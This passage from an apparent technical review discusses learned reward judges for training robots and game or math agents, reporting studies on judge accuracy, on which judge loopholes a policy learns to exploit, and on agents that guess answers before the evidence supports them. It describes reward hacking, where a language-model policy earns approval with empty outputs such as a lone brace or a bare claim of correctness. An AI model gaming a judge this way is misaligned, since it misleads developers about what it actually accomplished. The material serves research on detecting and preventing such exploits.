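MAE = (|r̂₁ − r₁| + … + |r̂_N − r_N|) / N,

where r̂ᵢ is the judge's grade for attempt i and rᵢ the correct grade. An MAE of 1 means that the judge is off by one grade on average. For a judge with 4 billion parameters, the error was 0.845 with all the training data, 1.075 without the shortened videos and 1.450 without either kind of artificial failure.

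Lee and colleagues tested 22 models on 2,831 attempts. Their own judge, with 8 billion parameters, had the lowest error at 0.665. GPT-5 mini followed at 0.691, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained for robotics, scored 0.906. The GPT and Gemini models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

The averages combine settings with very different errors. Gemini 3 Pro had an error of 0.395 on one set of robot recordings and 1.491 on another. Lee and colleagues' best judge had an error of 1.394 on recordings of a two-armed robot. The measure also doesn't distinguish scores that are too high from scores that are too low. Giving a 5 to an attempt that deserves a 3 produces the same error as giving a 3 to a perfect attempt, but only the first mistake can teach a robot to stop early.

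Even so, more accurate judges trained better robots in Lee and colleagues' experiments. In simulation, they compared judges saved at different stages of training, and accuracy on held-out attempts correlated with the robots' final success at r = 0.83. They then trained a real robot arm on two tasks, testing it 20 times on each:

| Source of reward | Judge's error | Moved a toy monkey onto a towel | Opened a drawer |
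|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 5% | 10% |
| Person | – | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 0.665 | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 10% | 45% |

The more accurate of the two judges gave much better results. Its results were worse than those from the person's rewards, but with 20 trials, part of that gap could be chance. Two judges are also too few to show how closely success follows accuracy in general.

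Gumbsch and colleagues got a very different result from the same RoboReward judge. In their simulated tasks, it failed to train a useful policy, whether they used its grades directly, rescaled them or counted 4 and 5 as success. They suspect that a judge trained mainly on videos of real robots doesn't transfer well to simulated ones. The most accurate judge in Lee and colleagues' test was therefore a poor choice for these tasks. The gap between camera footage and a game's cartoon graphics may be even larger.

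### Predicting which mistake an agent will exploit

A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set doesn't show which of its mistakes a policy will exploit, because that also depends on what the policy tends to do.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) turned this into a prediction that a developer can make before training. They studied mathematics rather than games, with a small language model answering problems and another language model judging whether the answers were correct. Such judges sometimes approve text that contains no solution, such as a single opening brace, the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim that the answer is correct.

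For each of 14 such patterns, Lyu and colleagues measured how often the starting policy produced it and how often the judge accepted it. With 256 answers in each training step, the expected number of false rewards for a pattern is

exposure = 256 × (share of answers with the pattern) × (share of those that the judge accepts).

Suppose the policy writes a lone brace in 1% of its answers and the judge accepts 90% of them. The exposure is 256 × 0.01 × 0.9 ≈ 2.3. If the policy only claims to be correct in 4% of its answers and the judge accepts 60% of these, the exposure is 256 × 0.04 × 0.6 ≈ 6.1. The judge accepts the brace more often, but the policy will collect more false rewards from the bare claim, so Lyu and colleagues would predict that the policy exploits the claim first.

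The original policy produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers, and runs without any intervention showed no exploitation. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the policy to produce each pattern at a chosen rate, which let them vary the policy's behavior while keeping the judge the same.

They then trained the policy in 36 runs with seven judges, and it exploited a pattern in 12 of them. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6, and it was the policy's most frequent pattern in 2. In six further runs, they added two patterns that ranked differently by exposure than by one of its two factors. The policy first exploited the pattern with higher exposure in all six.

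The judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether the policy would exploit it. On hard problems, the policy exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but it exploited the model that judge was made from, which had 93.3% accuracy, in only one run of three. The more accurate judge accepted the lone brace on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other. Ordinary wrong answers, which make up most of a test set, did not reveal this weakness.

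Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training method, GRPO, samples eight answers to each problem and compares each reward with the group's average. If the judge approves a share q of the eight, an approved answer receives the advantage

√(7(1 − q) / (8q)),

which determines how strongly training reinforces it. If an exploit is the only approved answer of eight, its advantage is about 2.5. If the judge approves five of the eight, it is about 0.7. This agrees with Shang and colleagues' analysis of policies whose average reward starts low, as it does in hard-exploration games.

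When Lyu and colleagues added a rule to reject the first pattern the policy exploited and repeated the run, the policy exploited another pattern only 10 or 20 training steps later than in the original run. In a few runs, the policy later switched to a pattern that the judge accepted more often. The exposure at the start had not predicted this switch.

A game developer could adapt the method by recording the starting policy's play, letting the judge score it and checking every approved episode against the game's internal state. Grouping the false approvals by behaviour would show which behaviours already earn them most often. This check would probably reveal if the judge approves standing under the key. It would miss exploits the agent can't yet perform, such as hallucinating the Oracle in NetHack, so the developer would have to repeat it as the policy improves. Lyu and colleagues also knew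 all 14 patterns in advance, but nobody can list every odd behaviour a game allows.

### Correct answers that deserve no credit

A judge that is always right about the result can still reward the wrong behaviour. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models on seven tasks in which the agent gathers evidence and then answers, including versions of Minesweeper, FrozenLake, Sokoban and a Minigrid task. The prompt told the agent to answer only once the evidence identified the answer.

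In the simplest task, an object lies under one of four cups. The agent has lifted cups 1 and 3 without finding it, so cups 2 and 4 are equally likely. If the agent now names cup 4, it has a 50% chance of being right. A reward for the final answer is the same whether the agent guessed correctly or relied on evidence. An agent that guesses correctly meets the goal of naming the right cup but ignores the instruction to wait. If the developer wants the agent to follow that instruction, the reward is a false positive.

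A judge that knows the hidden answer can make this worse. Sin and colleagues tested a judge that scored the agent's stated beliefs against the truth. If the object is under cup 4, an agent that says "cup 4" makes a true claim and gets full credit, while an agent that correctly says "cup 2 or cup 4" gets half.

Searching is still a better policy than guessing here when the outcome is rewarded. A guess between two cups earns 0.5 on average, while lifting one more cup before answering earns nearly 1 if the agent reads the evidence correctly. This is hard to learn from single episodes because half of the guesses receive full reward, while an agent that searches carefully but misreads the last picture receives nothing.

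Sin and colleagues replaced the outcome-based reward with one based on what the agent could know. The simulator lists every possible hidden answer and removes those the observations rule out, which gives the exact probability of each remaining answer. A program uses these probabilities to compute how a well-informed player would act, and the agent's reward is the logarithm of the probability that this player would choose the same action. With two cups left, lifting either one earns about 0, and naming either one earns about −7.4, wherever the object is.

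On new games of the seven kinds used in training, the share of episodes with a correct result was:

| Training signal | Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | Qwen3-VL, 4 billion | Qwen3.5, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.9% | 24.6% | 26.5% |
| Outcome only (GRPO) | 23.1% | 24.9% | 32.5% |
| Outcome and judge | 26.4% | 25.9% | 40.5% |
| Exact probabilities | 31.1% | 36.2% | 48.5% |

Training on the outcome alone barely helped the first two models. Training with the judge helped more on average, but those agents still gave 59% to 94% of their answers before they had enough evidence, compared with 35% to 43% for agents trained on exact probabilities. The agents trained on exact probabilities did better mainly because they waited longer. With the same amount of evidence, they were no more accurate than the untrained models.

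The comparison doesn't show how far the judge was at fault, because the judge scored only the agent's beliefs, and the decision to answer or continue still depended on the outcome reward. The two methods also used different training procedures. The exact calculation requires a simulator that can list all the hidden possibilities, which is feasible for cups or a small minefield but much harder for a whole NetHack dungeon. The habit of waiting carried over to simulated kitchen tasks for which Sin and colleagues had no such calculation. The three models' success rates on these tasks were 14 to 33 percentage points higher than those of the untrained models.
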